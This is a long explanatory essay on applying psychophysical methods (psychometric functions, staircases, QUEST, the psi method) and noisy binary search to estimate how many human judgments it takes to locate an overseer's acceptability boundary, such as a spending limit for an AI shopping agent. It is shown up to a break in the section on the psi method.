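# How many human judgments it takes to locate a value boundary

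## What does it mean to measure a value boundary?

A value boundary is the point at which a person stops accepting what an AI system does and starts rejecting it. Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, need to know where these boundaries lie. Otherwise an agent may cross one and do something nobody wanted, or stay so far inside it that it keeps asking the user for permission. The obvious way to find a boundary is to show the person some cases and ask whether each is acceptable. People tire of answering, so it matters how many questions this takes. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how sensations depend on physical stimuli, have long worked on a similar problem, using yes-or-no answers to find the faintest light or sound a person can notice.

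An AI agent might be allowed to buy things without asking the person it works for. That person doesn't mind when it reorders coffee filters but would mind a great deal if it ordered a refrigerator. The person is the overseer, a term used here for anyone whose judgment is meant to decide what an AI system may do, including paid raters and members of the public. A judgment is one person's answer, "acceptable" or "not acceptable", to one case. In this example, prices start at 1 dollar and double ten times to 1,024 dollars, which gives eleven prices. The overseer's true boundary is 64 dollars, six doublings above the lowest price. Counting in doublings assumes that the step from 8 to 16 dollars matters about as much to the overseer as the step from 512 to 1,024.

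The 64-dollar figure is invented, but the situation is realistic. *Preference Is Not Permission*, a 2026 paper on shopping agents, cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. YouGov found that 81% of likely adopters of AI agents would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than 100 dollars without authorization, and 48% would not allow more than 25.

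### The curve behind the answers

An overseer with a boundary at 64 dollars does not accept everything at 63 and reject everything at 65. Faced with a string of 70-dollar purchases, most people would let some through and stop others. So the thing to measure is a curve, the psychometric function, which here gives the probability of a "not acceptable" answer at each price. Four numbers describe it fully, as Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, set out:

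ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x; a, s)

F is any S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The threshold, a, sets where on the scale the curve climbs. The spread, s, sets how gradual the climb is, so a small spread means a steep slope. The lower asymptote, γ, is the rate at which the overseer rejects even trivial purchases, and the upper asymptote, 1 − λ, is the rejection rate for enormous ones. Ideally those rates would be 0% and 100%, but people sometimes hit the wrong key. Olman (2022), in *Psychometric Functions*, calls these mistakes "finger errors" and gives them as a reason the top of the curve sometimes stays below 100%. Psychophysicists use the term "lapses" for answers that do not depend on the case shown. Lapses can distort an estimate badly enough to need separate treatment.

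With no lapses, and with the common logistic curve for F, the formula shrinks to

P(reject) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − a)/s))

where x is the price in doublings above 1 dollar. For the example, a = 6 and s = 0.5. The values below are calculations from this formula and do not come from any experiment.

| Price | Doublings from the boundary | P(reject) |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | −2 | 2% |
| $32 | −1 | 12% |
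| $64 | 0 | 50% |
| $128 | +1 | 88% |
| $256 | +2 | 98% |

The overseer wavers mostly on purchases between about 44 and 94 dollars, where the chance of rejection climbs from 25% to 75%, and is fairly predictable outside that range. A larger spread, s, widens this range. If s were 1 instead of 0.5, the overseer would reject a 128-dollar purchase only 73% of the time, compared with 98% if s were 0.25.

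The acceptability boundary, the price that the overseer accepts half the time, equals a if the two asymptotes are ideal or fall short of ideal by the same amount. If the overseer errs more often in one direction than the other, the boundary differs slightly from a.

Treutwein and Strasburger used the logistic curve for convenience, without theoretical commitment, and noted that data rarely show which S-shaped curve fits best. Their more worrying observation is that most practical procedures estimate only one or two of the curve's four parameters and assume plausible values for the rest, often with no justification for the value chosen for the slope. The 0.5 in the example is one such assumed value. A wrong assumption can bias the threshold estimate.

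An investigator can use the curve without assuming that the overseer has the number 64 in mind, or any sharp inner line at all. Treutwein and Strasburger make the same point about the senses. A response threshold is by definition a point on the curve, and the curve describes and predicts behaviour whether or not a "true" threshold exists behind it. This modest notion of a value boundary may be enough for an agent that has to decide whether to ask before buying.

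### From right answers to a personal criterion

The idea goes back to Gustav Fechner, whose *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860) treated the relation between stimulus and sensation as something that could be measured. One of his procedures, the method of correct and incorrect cases, is still used and is now called the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter picks a fixed set of stimulus levels, presents each one many times, and fits a curve to the share of each answer at each level. The method is reliable but slow. In *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*, Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent (2026) estimate that one dependable curve takes 100 to 150 trials.

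The curve means something different when the method is applied to purchases instead of lights. In a detection task, the light was either on or off, so the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong. There is no such fact to settle the question "is 70 dollars acceptable?" *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) describes John Mollon's "pigeon test" for distinguishing these two kinds of task. If an experimenter could train a pigeon to do the task by rewarding correct responses, the task concerns what an observer can tell apart. If not, it concerns how things appear to the observer. The purchasing question fails the test because training an overseer with feedback on which purchases were "really" acceptable would create a boundary rather than locate an existing one.

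Which quantity is being measured matters more than whether there is a right answer. Morgan and colleagues point out that every psychometric function yields two measurements. The slope reflects how well the observer discriminates, and the midpoint reflects the observer's bias, including the criterion, the private rule a person uses to turn an uncertain impression into a yes or a no. Much of sensory research treats the criterion as a nuisance, but for the overseer it is what they want to measure, since 64 dollars is where this person draws the line.

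In one of the experiments that Morgan and colleagues review, observers judged whether the middle of three dots sat above or below the line through the outer two. When unsure, they guessed in one condition and always answered "up" in another. The midpoint of the curve differed between the conditions, but the slope did not. We therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether observers' perception changed or only their rule for answering.

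Now suppose the overseer takes part in a survey, feels watched, and adopts the rule "when in doubt, say no". The measured boundary drops to perhaps 45 dollars, and the curve looks just as steep and orderly as before. The new boundary could reflect the person's value or just a habit of answering surveys. This distinction seems not to matter if the overseer would be equally cautious at home, since someone who says no when in doubt presumably wants an agent that holds back when in doubt. It does seem to matter if the caution came from the survey, and the yes-or-no answers can't show which case applies. A clean curve is therefore evidence that the person applied a consistent criterion, but it isn't enough to show that the criterion reflects a considered value.

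Detection tasks also depend partly on the observer's criterion. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* explains that two observers with the same experience of a faint stimulus may differ in whether they report seeing it, depending on how liberal a criterion each adopts, and that the payoffs for different answers can shift that criterion. Psychophysicists can address this by presenting two or more stimuli together and asking for a comparison. That is of little use for locating a value boundary, because comparisons give the order of the cases but not the point where the verdict changes. An overseer asked which of two purchases is more objectionable could always pick the 128-dollar one over the 32-dollar one and still reject both, or accept both.

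### Why not just ask how aligned the system seems?

A quicker approach would be a questionnaire. The best developed one is the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, which Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built using standard methods of psychological testing and describe in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They collected 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires, cut them to 106 with the help of experts, and had 607 people assess those items after viewing one of six scenarios, among them an autonomous car and a medical care robot. They then confirmed the scale's structure with a separate sample of 259 people. Of the 13 items in the final scale, eight concern whether the system seems to understand the user's values ("can put itself in my shoes"), and five concern whether its actions reflect them ("I reject this system's preferred action").

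The scale detects differences that it should. People who watched a car make a risky left turn rated it about 0.8 standard deviations lower on the action items than people who watched a careful one. But the scale doesn't locate a boundary. An overseer may give an agent a middling score because it spent 90 dollars without asking, or because it pestered them over a 5-dollar purchase, and the designer can't tell from the score where to set the limit. The last of the items just quoted is close to a judgment in the sense used here, but it applies to whatever the system happened to do, not to a series of cases chosen to bracket a boundary.

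Hegemann and colleagues argue that AI systems will act in situations no study can realistically cover, so measurements tied to a particular task reveal little about behaviour beyond it, while a general impression of alignment may carry over. This is a good objection to describing a person's values as a collection of boundaries, and their opening example supports it. An assistant refuses a student's request for a thesis extension because its user has refused such requests before, but this time the user would have agreed because the student's emergency was so serious. More judgments along a single scale, such as length of extension, would not have prevented the mistake, and whether a single scale exists at all is a serious question for the purchasing example too. Still, the agent with a payment card has to do something at 70 dollars, and its designer can work out what from a boundary but not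 from an alignment score.

### How direct the evidence is

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no paper that reports using a staircase, QUEST or the psi method on judgments of how acceptable an AI system's behaviour is. All three are adaptive methods, which choose each new case based on the answers so far. The case for using them on values therefore rests on combining methods from psychophysics with evidence about people from separate studies of moral judgment and of automation.

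Among related published work, *Preference Is Not Permission* is the closest in subject. It examines how far an agent may proceed toward a purchase on its own once it has found a suitable item. The factors it lists include whether the purchase is reversible and how the price compares with what the user normally pays, so price alone doesn't determine the answer.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a closer method in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid, whose reliability sometimes fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants pressed a button when they thought the aid had got worse. For half of them to have reported a failure after 100 trials, reliability had to drop by about 2.5 points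 if the aid had started out 75% reliable, and by about 4.6 points if it had started at 90%. These are proper psychometric functions for judgments about an automated system, but the task has a right answer because the aid either had or had not deteriorated.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked people in South Korea and China to rate the acceptability of traffic risks at eight frequencies. Half of the Korean participants accepted a yearly death risk of about 10 in a million from human-driven cars and about 2.2 in a million from self-driving ones. The self-driving figure is a boundary for the behaviour of an AI system, on a scale where each step multiplies the one before, as in the purchasing example. But it is a boundary for the group, because acceptance falls as different people stop accepting at different points, and the curve doesn't show how much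 any one of them wavers. Likewise, the YouGov figures put the halfway point for likely adopters a little above 25 dollars, but an individual adopter's limit may be elsewhere.

*Interindividual neural differences in moral decision-making* (Wolff, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues, 2019) is the closest precedent for measuring one person's moral boundary. Its introduction uses driverless cars as motivation, but the study is not about AI behaviour. Participants judged a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which killing some people saves others. Each picture showed twelve stick figures divided into killed and saved, and participants had two seconds to answer whether the ratio was acceptable. They saw each of eleven ratios ten times, in random order. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to each person's yes and no answers and took the crossing point as that person's threshold. Among the 34 people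 analysed, thresholds ranged from one killed for eleven saved to five killed for seven saved, which was the most common threshold.

The basic procedure works on moral questions, at least in the sense that it gives each person a threshold and the thresholds differ. It is less clear how many of the answers were fresh judgments. The researchers concede that so much repetition may have led to habituation. A participant who recognises a picture can repeat an earlier answer without thinking about it again, which would make the curve look steeper than the underlying attitude warrants.

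The design also took many judgments. It needed 110 for one threshold, in line with the 100 to 150 trials that Aguilar and colleagues quote for sensory work. The purchasing scale has eleven prices too, so the same design would take 110 judgments there. By the formula above, the overseer would give the same answer at least 98% of the time at eight of those eleven prices, so 80 of the 110 questions would be about purchases on which this person hardly ever wavers.

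## How few judgments could be enough in principle?

Better-chosen questions would reduce the number of judgments below 110, but how far depends on how the overseer answers. The easiest approach is to start with an overseer far more consistent than any real person, then add human faults. Figures without a named source are calculations for the purchasing example.

### A perfectly consistent overseer

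Suppose the overseer accepts every purchase below 64 dollars and rejects every purchase above it. The designer can narrow down this boundary with binary search, which means always asking about the middle of the remaining range, measured here in doublings. The range starts at ten doublings, from 1 to 1,024 dollars, so the first question is about 32 dollars, five doublings up. The overseer accepts, so the boundary must be above 32 dollars. The middle of the remaining range is 181 dollars, which the overseer rejects. The next four questions are about 76 dollars (rejected), 49 (accepted), 61 (accepted) and 68 (rejected). After six answers, the boundary must lie between 61 and 68 dollars.

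Each answer halves the range. A designer who wants to locate the boundary to within a quarter of a doubling, or about 19% in price, has 10/0.25 = 40 places to choose between, and log2(40) is about 5.3, so six judgments are enough. Five would not be enough, because five yes-or-no answers can form only 32 patterns, fewer than the 40 places. With only four more judgments, ten in all, this overseer could locate the boundary to within a hundredth of a doubling, which is less than 1% in price.

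### Answers that are wrong at a constant rate

People make mistakes, and the simplest way to model this is to assume that the overseer gives the opposite of the intended answer with some fixed probability p, whatever the price. Ordinary binary search works badly under this assumption because it never returns to a range it has ruled out. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all six are right only 53% of the time.

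Information theory sets a limit on how well any other method could do. It uses the binary entropy,

H(p) = −p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p)

which measures, in bits, how uncertain a yes-or-no event of probability p is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Here the uncertain event is whether the overseer slipped. A reliable answer carries at most one bit, and the possibility of a slip takes away H(p) of it, so each judgment carries at most 1 − H(p) bits. Picking out one of 40 places still takes 5.3 bits. With p = 0.1 each judgment is worth at most 0.53 bits, so the designer needs about 10 of them. With p = 0.2 it is worth 0.28 bits, and the number rises to about 19. At p = 0.5 the answers are coin tosses and no number is enough.

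Those figures leave out the extra judgments needed to be confident in the result. The lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) counts these in a second term, which covers telling the right place from its two immediate neighbours. If the designer accepts a 5% chance of ending up in the wrong place, the two terms add up to about 13 judgments at p = 0.1 and 25 at p = 0.2. The bound is exact only for very long scales, so these numbers are rough for a scale with 40 places.

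*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces a method that approaches the limit to Horstein's 1963 work on communication. A sender transmits a number over a line that garbles some of the bits, and the sender can see what arrived. The sender repeatedly reports whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current beliefs. In the search for a value boundary, the designer corresponds to the receiver and the overseer to the unreliable line.

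Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016) describe the procedure in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*. The designer starts with a probability distribution over where the boundary might be and asks about its median. The designer then multiplies the probability on the side the answer indicates by 2(1 − p), multiplies the probability on the other side by 2p, and asks about the new median. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong (p = 0.1) and all positions are equally likely at first, the first question is again about 32 dollars. If the overseer accepts, the probability that the boundary lies above 32 dollars rises to 90%, but 10% stays below, so the second question is about 149 dollars rather than 181. If the overseer rejects that, the probability below 32 dollars rises to 18%, because the first answer is now slightly more likely to have been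 a mistake.

Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed a version of this for a finite list of places in 1974. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives a form of their guarantee that works out at an average of at most 24 judgments for 95% certainty at p = 0.1. On such a short scale, plain repetition does about as well. A designer who asks each of the six binary-search questions until three answers agree will need 20 judgments on average and find the right place 95% of the time. In experiments on a harder version of the problem, Gretta and Price found that their Bayesian algorithm beat repetition on lists of a thousand places or more, which is many more places than anyone needs for a spending limit.

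If the overseer slips at a constant rate, the search takes longer, but the error still shrinks exponentially with the number of answers. At p = 0.1, reducing the error to a hundredth of a doubling would take about 19 judgments, compared with 10 for the perfect overseer.

### Answers that waver near the boundary

The overseer in the example is 98% predictable at 16 dollars and no more predictable than a coin toss at 64, so a constant error rate does not describe them. Gretta and Price point to the same difficulty in toxicology, where researchers look for the dose that kills half of a population and the answers become less reliable as the tested dose approaches it. Binary search quickly moves its questions into the region where a single answer is least reliable.

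How much does one answer tell the designer in that case? Write P for the probability that the overseer rejects a purchase at price x. On the logistic curve, if the boundary a moves up a little, P falls at a rate of P(1 − P)/s, where s is the spread. The answer itself varies at random, with variance P(1 − P). A judgment is informative when a small shift of the boundary changes P a lot compared with this random variation, and the Fisher information expresses that by dividing the square of the rate by the variance:

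I = [P(1 − P)/s]² / [P(1 − P)] = P(1 − P)/s²

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so the most informative question is the one at the boundary, and it is worth 1/(4s²). Information from independent answers adds up, which gives n/(4s²) for n questions asked there. By a general result called the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than one divided by the information. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is therefore at best

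standard error = 2s/√n

With s = 0.5, the standard error after n judgments is 1/√n doublings. It is a quarter of a doubling after sixteen judgments and a tenth after a hundred.

The 16 judgments here and the 10 in the constant-error case meet different standards, so they can't be compared directly. With 16 judgments, the standard error is a quarter of a doubling, and about two-thirds of such estimates would fall between 54 and 76 dollars. For 95% to fall in that range, the designer needs about 62 judgments.

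The bigger change is that the error in locating the boundary now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, instead of exponentially. Suppose the designer wants to know whether the boundary is above or below 67 dollars, a price at which the overseer rejects purchases 53% of the time. The share of rejections has a random error of about 0.5/√n, so it takes about 230 answers just to bring that error down to the three-point difference from an even split that the designer is trying to detect. At 128 dollars the difference is 38 points, and a handful of answers is enough to detect it. Each time the designer halves the distance to the boundary, the difference roughly halves too, and the number of answers needed to detect it quadruples. Locating the boundary to within a hundredth of a doubling took 10 judgments with the perfect overseer and takes 10,000 with this one.

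Clever question design doesn't get around this. Frazier and colleagues adapted probabilistic bisection to answers of this kind by repeating each question until the yes or no answers clearly favor one side. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of different prices tested, but the number of repeats at each price grows without limit. Relative to the total number of answers, the error they could guarantee shrinks at close to, but no faster than, the square-root rate.

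An agent may not need this much precision, since the overseer wavers near the boundary anyway. If the designer mistakenly sets the limit at 76 dollars, the agent will sometimes make a purchase that the overseer would reject 62% of the time instead of 50%. This error is small, and collecting 100 judgments to remove most of it seems excessive for household shopping, though it may be justified for decisions with more at stake.

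### What badly placed questions cost

To reach the bound, the designer must ask every question at the boundary, but its location is what the questions are meant to find. The designer can instead ask each question at the current best estimate. Kim, Ahn and Min (2025) analyzed this approach in *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*. They studied exams that adapt to the candidate, whose unknown ability corresponds to the boundary here, and they mention learning human preferences as another use. Testers had long picked the question with the most Fisher information as a rule of thumb. Kim and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of response curves including the logistic, no other rule makes the chance of a large error fall faster in the long run. The proof assumes that the shape of the curve is known and gives little guidance on the first dozen questions, when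 the best estimate may be far off.

Judgments far from the boundary provide little information. At 16 or 256 dollars, two doublings from the boundary, P(1 − P) is about 0.018 and the information is 0.07, compared with 1 at the boundary. The designer would need 14 judgments at either amount to learn as much as from one at 64 dollars.

| Price of the purchase | Information per judgment | Judgments equal to one at $64 |
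|---|---|---|
| $64 | 1.00 | 1 |
| $32 or $128 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| $16 or $256 | 0.07 | 14 |
| $8 or $512 | 0.01 | about 100 |

King-Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, explain the reason with an example from vision. If a person always sees a light, the experimenter learns that the threshold is well below that brightness but not how far below. Similarly, if an overseer always rejects a 512-dollar purchase, we can't tell from those rejections whether the limit is 50 dollars or 90.

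The same arithmetic applies to the design with eleven prices and ten judgments at each. One judgment at each price gives a total information of 2.0, nearly all of it from $32, $64 and $128. The full 110 judgments therefore give 20, the same as 20 judgments at the boundary would give.

Psychophysicists have a standard way to express such comparisons. Taylor and Creelman proposed it in 1967 and called it the sweat factor: the number of trials multiplied by the variance of the resulting estimate. A method that makes the observer work hard for little precision has a high sweat factor. Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, gives the ideal value that Taylor later derived,

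K = φ(1 − φ) / slope²

where φ is the response probability the experimenter is looking for and the slope is that of the curve at that point. For the logistic curve at 50% the slope is 1/(4s), so K comes to 4s², which is the bound 2s/√n in another form. Dividing the ideal sweat factor by the actual one gives the efficiency of a method. The eleven-price design scores 18%.

The measure is still in use. *How Does Inattention Influence the Robustness and Efficiency of Adaptive Procedures* (Xu, Hülsmeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a normalised efficiency index to compare hearing tests. The index also counts sham trials against each method, which contain no sound and serve only to check on the listener. A designer who adds obvious cases to check whether the overseer is paying attention should count them too.

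The ideal formula also applies to points other than the halfway point. A cautious designer might look for the price that the overseer rejects only 5% of the time, which is 23 dollars on the example curve. K is 5.3 there instead of 1, so finding that price directly with a standard error of a quarter of a doubling takes 84 judgments. The designer could instead locate the 50% point with 16 judgments and calculate the 5% point from the assumed spread of 0.5. But if the spread is really 1, the overseer would reject 19% of purchases at 23 dollars.

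### How close real methods come

Simulations suggest that good methods get fairly near the bound. Emerson (1984), in *Observations on a maximum likelihood method of sequential threshold estimation*, simulated yes-or-no answers from a logistic curve and placed each question at the most likely position of the threshold given the answers so far. The simulations assumed a known spread and started between 5 and 10 spreads away from the threshold. Reaching a standard error of half a spread, which is a quarter of a doubling in the example, took about 20 trials. A simplified version that takes its step sizes from a printed table needed 25. The bound is 16, so the efficiencies are about 80% and 64%. The extra trials were mostly used to get close to the threshold.

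Watson and Fitzhugh (1990), in *The method of constant stimuli is inefficient*, compared fixed question sets with QUEST, a Bayesian method that places each question near the current best estimate of the threshold. The fixed sets were 20% to 40% as efficient as QUEST, and a widely used staircase method was about half as efficient. They were replying to Simpson, whose simulations two years earlier had shown fixed sets doing about as well as adaptive methods. Simpson had chosen the range of test levels so that it always contained the threshold, and had made the range narrow only when it was also well centred. Watson and Fitzhugh objected that an experimenter who knew enough to do this would not need an experiment. Their objection seems right, and it is stronger for values, because a designer knows less about a stranger's spending limit than a vision scientist knows about eyesight.

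Karmali, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2015), in *Determining thresholds using adaptive procedures and psychometric fits*, measured efficiency against the Cramér–Rao bound in a task where people judged which direction they were moving. Three of the best procedures reached efficiencies between 41% and 58% at 50 trials and up to 84% at 200. These percentages are for estimating the spread of the curve, which is harder than finding its midpoint, so they probably understate the efficiency possible when locating only a boundary. The study tested both people and simulated observers, and the people performed about as the theory predicted.

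Yes-or-no questions, which suit a value boundary, also need fewer trials than the forced-choice tasks that much of sensory research prefers, in which the observer picks which of two presentations contained the signal. Guessing gets half of the forced-choice trials right, which leaves the curve only half as steep. McKee, Klein and Teller (1985), in *Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions*, calculated that forced choice needs about four times as many trials for the same standard error. The data in *New approaches to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task* also show a higher sweat factor for forced choice than for three yes-or-no procedures.

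### The best case in numbers

Solving the bound for n gives n = (2s / standard error)². The table applies this formula to three spreads and three levels of precision. These figures assume that a single scale describes the cases, that the designer already knows the spread, that the overseer's answers are independent and free of lapses, that the boundary does not move, and that every question falls on the boundary.

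| Desired standard error | Typical range around $64 | Spread 0.25 | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 doublings | $54 to $76 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.1 doublings | $60 to $69 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.05 doublings | $62 to $66 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |

The 4 in the first row cannot be achieved in practice, because a designer who starts with a range of ten doublings needs several judgments just to get near the boundary. Emerson's simulations suggest adding about four to the 16.

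Knowing the spread matters more than it may seem to. McKee and colleagues warn that the simple formula for the standard error, which assumes the slope is known, can seriously understate the error when trials are few or poorly centred. Gretta and Price assume only that rejection never becomes less likely as the price rises, so their guarantee must hold even for an overseer whose answers are barely better than coin tosses at every price. If a price counts as close enough when the overseer rejects it between 38% and 62% of the time (within a quarter of a doubling in the example), the main term of their formula comes to about 120 judgments.

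## How do staircases, QUEST and the psi method choose the next question?

Adaptive methods are designed to place questions near the boundary even though its location is unknown. A staircase uses only the latest answer or two. QUEST uses every answer to update a probability for each possible boundary location, and the psi method does the same for each combination of boundary and spread. As before, figures without a named source are calculations for the purchasing example.

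### Staircases

The designer picks a starting price and a step size. The next price is one step higher if the overseer accepts a purchase and one step lower if the overseer rejects it. Psychophysicists call this the one-up one-down rule.

The prices settle around the one that the overseer rejects half the time. If the overseer rejects a price with probability P, the next price is a step lower with probability P and a step higher with probability 1 − P, so it rises by 1 − 2P steps on average. At 32 dollars, where P is 12%, the staircase rises by 0.76 steps on average, and at 128 dollars it falls by the same amount. The average move is zero only at 64 dollars, where P is 50%. This works even if the designer doesn't know the spread.

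The table shows a plausible run for the overseer in the example. It starts at 16 dollars with steps of two doublings and switches to single doublings after the first change of direction, which psychophysicists call a reversal.

| Judgment | Price | Answer | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16 | accept | |
| 2 | $64 | accept | |
| 3 | $256 | reject | yes |
| 4 | $128 | reject | |
| 5 | $64 | accept | yes |
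| 6 | $128 | reject | yes |
| 7 | $64 | reject | |
| 8 | $32 | accept | yes |
| 9 | $64 | accept | |
| 10 | $128 | reject | yes |

To get an estimate, the designer drops the first reversal, which mostly reflects the starting point, and averages the other four, which lie at 6, 7, 5 and 7 doublings. The average is 6.25 doublings, or 76 dollars. The ten judgments carry about as much information as 5.8 judgments at the boundary would, so the standard error is at least 0.41 doublings. The estimate is off by only a quarter of a doubling, which is slightly better than would be typical.

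The choice of step size trades speed against precision. With steps of a quarter of a doubling and a start at 1 dollar, the overseer would have to accept 24 purchases in a row before the staircase reached 64 dollars. With steps of two doublings, the staircase would keep returning to 16 and 256 dollars, where answers reveal little about the boundary. Experimenters usually start with large steps and then shrink them. Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992), in *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*, simulated hearing tests with steps of 5 decibels until the second reversal and 2 decibels after it, and treated the early answers as practice. They estimated the threshold by averaging the top and bottom of each later climb. An experimenter can stop after a fixed number of answers or a fixed number of reversals, but with reversals the length of the session isn't known in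 advance.

A designer who wants a more cautious limit than the 50% point can change the rule. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes rules that can require several answers before a move. In a hearing test with the two-down one-up rule, two correct answers in a row make the sound fainter and one wrong answer makes it louder. The equivalent for a spending limit is to raise the price after two acceptances in a row and lower it after any rejection. If A is the chance of acceptance, the price rises with probability A² and falls otherwise. The two balance when A² = 0.5, which gives A = 70.7%. Teaching slides by Tan and Pizlo give the same calculation for a rule that requires four in a row, where A⁴ = 0.5 and A = 84.1%.

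| Acceptances needed to raise the price | Acceptance rate where it settles | Price in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $64 |
| 2 | 70.7% | $47 |
| 3 | 79.4% | $40 |
| 4 | 84.1% | $36 |

Requiring more acceptances before each increase quickly becomes impractical as the target rejection rate falls. To settle at 23 dollars, which the overseer rejects 5% of the time, the staircase would need 13 or 14 acceptances in a row before each increase.

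An overseer will also soon notice that every yes in a staircase brings a higher price, and may start saying no to stop the price rising, as people do when they haggle. In *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) raise a related worry that a long series of similar stimuli in a vision test could itself change how the observer sees and answers. A designer can make a staircase harder to spot by running two from different starting prices and switching between them at random.

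### QUEST

A staircase chooses each question without using most of the overseer's earlier answers. In the table, the rejection at 256 dollars doesn't affect the tenth question, although it is still evidence about the boundary. QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli introduced in 1983, uses all the answers so far.

1. Give each possible boundary a probability. This starting distribution is the prior. Also assume a value for the spread.
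2. Ask about the current best estimate of the boundary.
3. For each possible boundary, use the assumed curve to work out how likely the overseer's answer would be if that boundary were the true one. Multiply the boundary's probability by this likelihood, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of answers or when the distribution is narrow enough.

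Suppose the designer considers the eleven prices equally likely as boundaries and assumes a spread of 0.5. The distribution's average is 5 doublings, so the first question is about 32 dollars. The overseer accepts. This answer would have a probability of 0.88 if the boundary were 64 dollars, 0.5 if it were 32 dollars and 0.12 if it were 16 dollars. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these values and rescaling raises the probability of a 64-dollar boundary from 9.1% to 16.0% and lowers that of a 16-dollar boundary from 9.1% to 2.2%.

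| Possible boundary | At the start | After accepting $32 | After also rejecting $203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 or less | 36.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| $16 | 9.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| $32 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| $64 | 9.1% | 16.0% | 31.7% |
| $128 | 9.1% | 17.9% | 29.0% |
| $256 | 9.1% | 18.1% | 12.7% |
| $512 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| $1,024 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 0.3% |

The new average is 7.67 doublings, which puts the second question at about 203 dollars. The overseer rejects that, so the average falls to 6.33 doublings and the third question is at about 80 dollars, a third of a doubling from the true boundary. A real program would use a much finer grid.

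Like the probabilistic bisection of the previous section, QUEST multiplies probabilities after each answer. Bisection uses the same factor for every price on the same side of the question, while QUEST's factor depends on how far each price is from the one asked about. For example, an acceptance at 32 dollars sharply lowers the probability that the boundary is 8 dollars, but only slightly lowers the probability that it is 32.

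The original QUEST placed each question at the most probable boundary, while ZEST, a later version by King-Smith and colleagues, places it at the probability-weighted average of the possible boundaries, as in the example.

The designer can use the prior to draw on what other people have said. YouGov's figures on spending limits could serve as a starting point, but they would mislead the designer about somebody who is happy with 500 dollars. Lesmes and colleagues simulated this problem in a vision test. A confident prior centred on the right value sped up the estimate, while an equally confident one centred on the wrong value took about 20 trials to overcome and left some bias. After a few trials, it made almost no difference whether a vague prior was centred correctly. A vague prior therefore looks like the better choice for a stranger's spending limit.

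### What a wrong spread does

QUEST needs a value for the spread, which the designer usually has to guess. The guess determines how far each answer moves the estimate. When every question is placed at the current estimate, the nth answer moves the estimate by roughly 2s/n doublings, where s is the assumed spread. With s = 0.5, the tenth answer moves it by about a tenth of a doubling.

Suppose the designer assumes a spread of 0.25 for an overseer whose real spread is 1. The tenth answer then moves the estimate by only a twentieth of a doubling, which is too little to correct an early mistake. Halving an early error now takes about sixteen times as many answers, rather than about twice as many with the right spread. Guessing too high does much less harm. If the assumed spread is twice the real one, the estimate fluctuates more, and the designer needs about a third more answers for the same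 precision.

The reported precision will be wrong too. After 16 answers, the designer who assumed a spread of 0.25 believes the standard error is an eighth of a doubling. If the overseer's spread is actually 1, no method could get the standard error below half a doubling with that many answers.

In *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) found that people's spreads in a test of depth vision varied more than a hundredfold. Their simulations showed that fixing the spread at a wrong value can bias the threshold. They recommend assuming a somewhat wider spread than is typical, between the 60th and 80th percentile of the population, which fits the arithmetic above. With a spread chosen this way, ZEST was less biased and more precise than five more elaborate methods, including versions of psi.

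Those were forced-choice tasks, where guessing keeps performance above a minimum and makes the curve lopsided. A yes-or-no curve is roughly symmetrical around its midpoint, so errors on the two sides tend to cancel. Lesmes and colleagues therefore expect a wrong spread to have very little effect on the threshold estimate. For a spending limit, this means the main dangers of a wrong spread are slow correction and false confidence. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues' remedy also depends on a survey of people's spreads, which a designer would first have to carry out for purchases.

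### The psi method

Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler published the psi method in 1999 to avoid guessing the spread. It uses a grid in which each cell pairs one boundary with one spread. The grid in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, for example, has 79 thresholds and 12 slopes, for a total of 948 candidate curves. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates the probability of every cell, as in QUEST.

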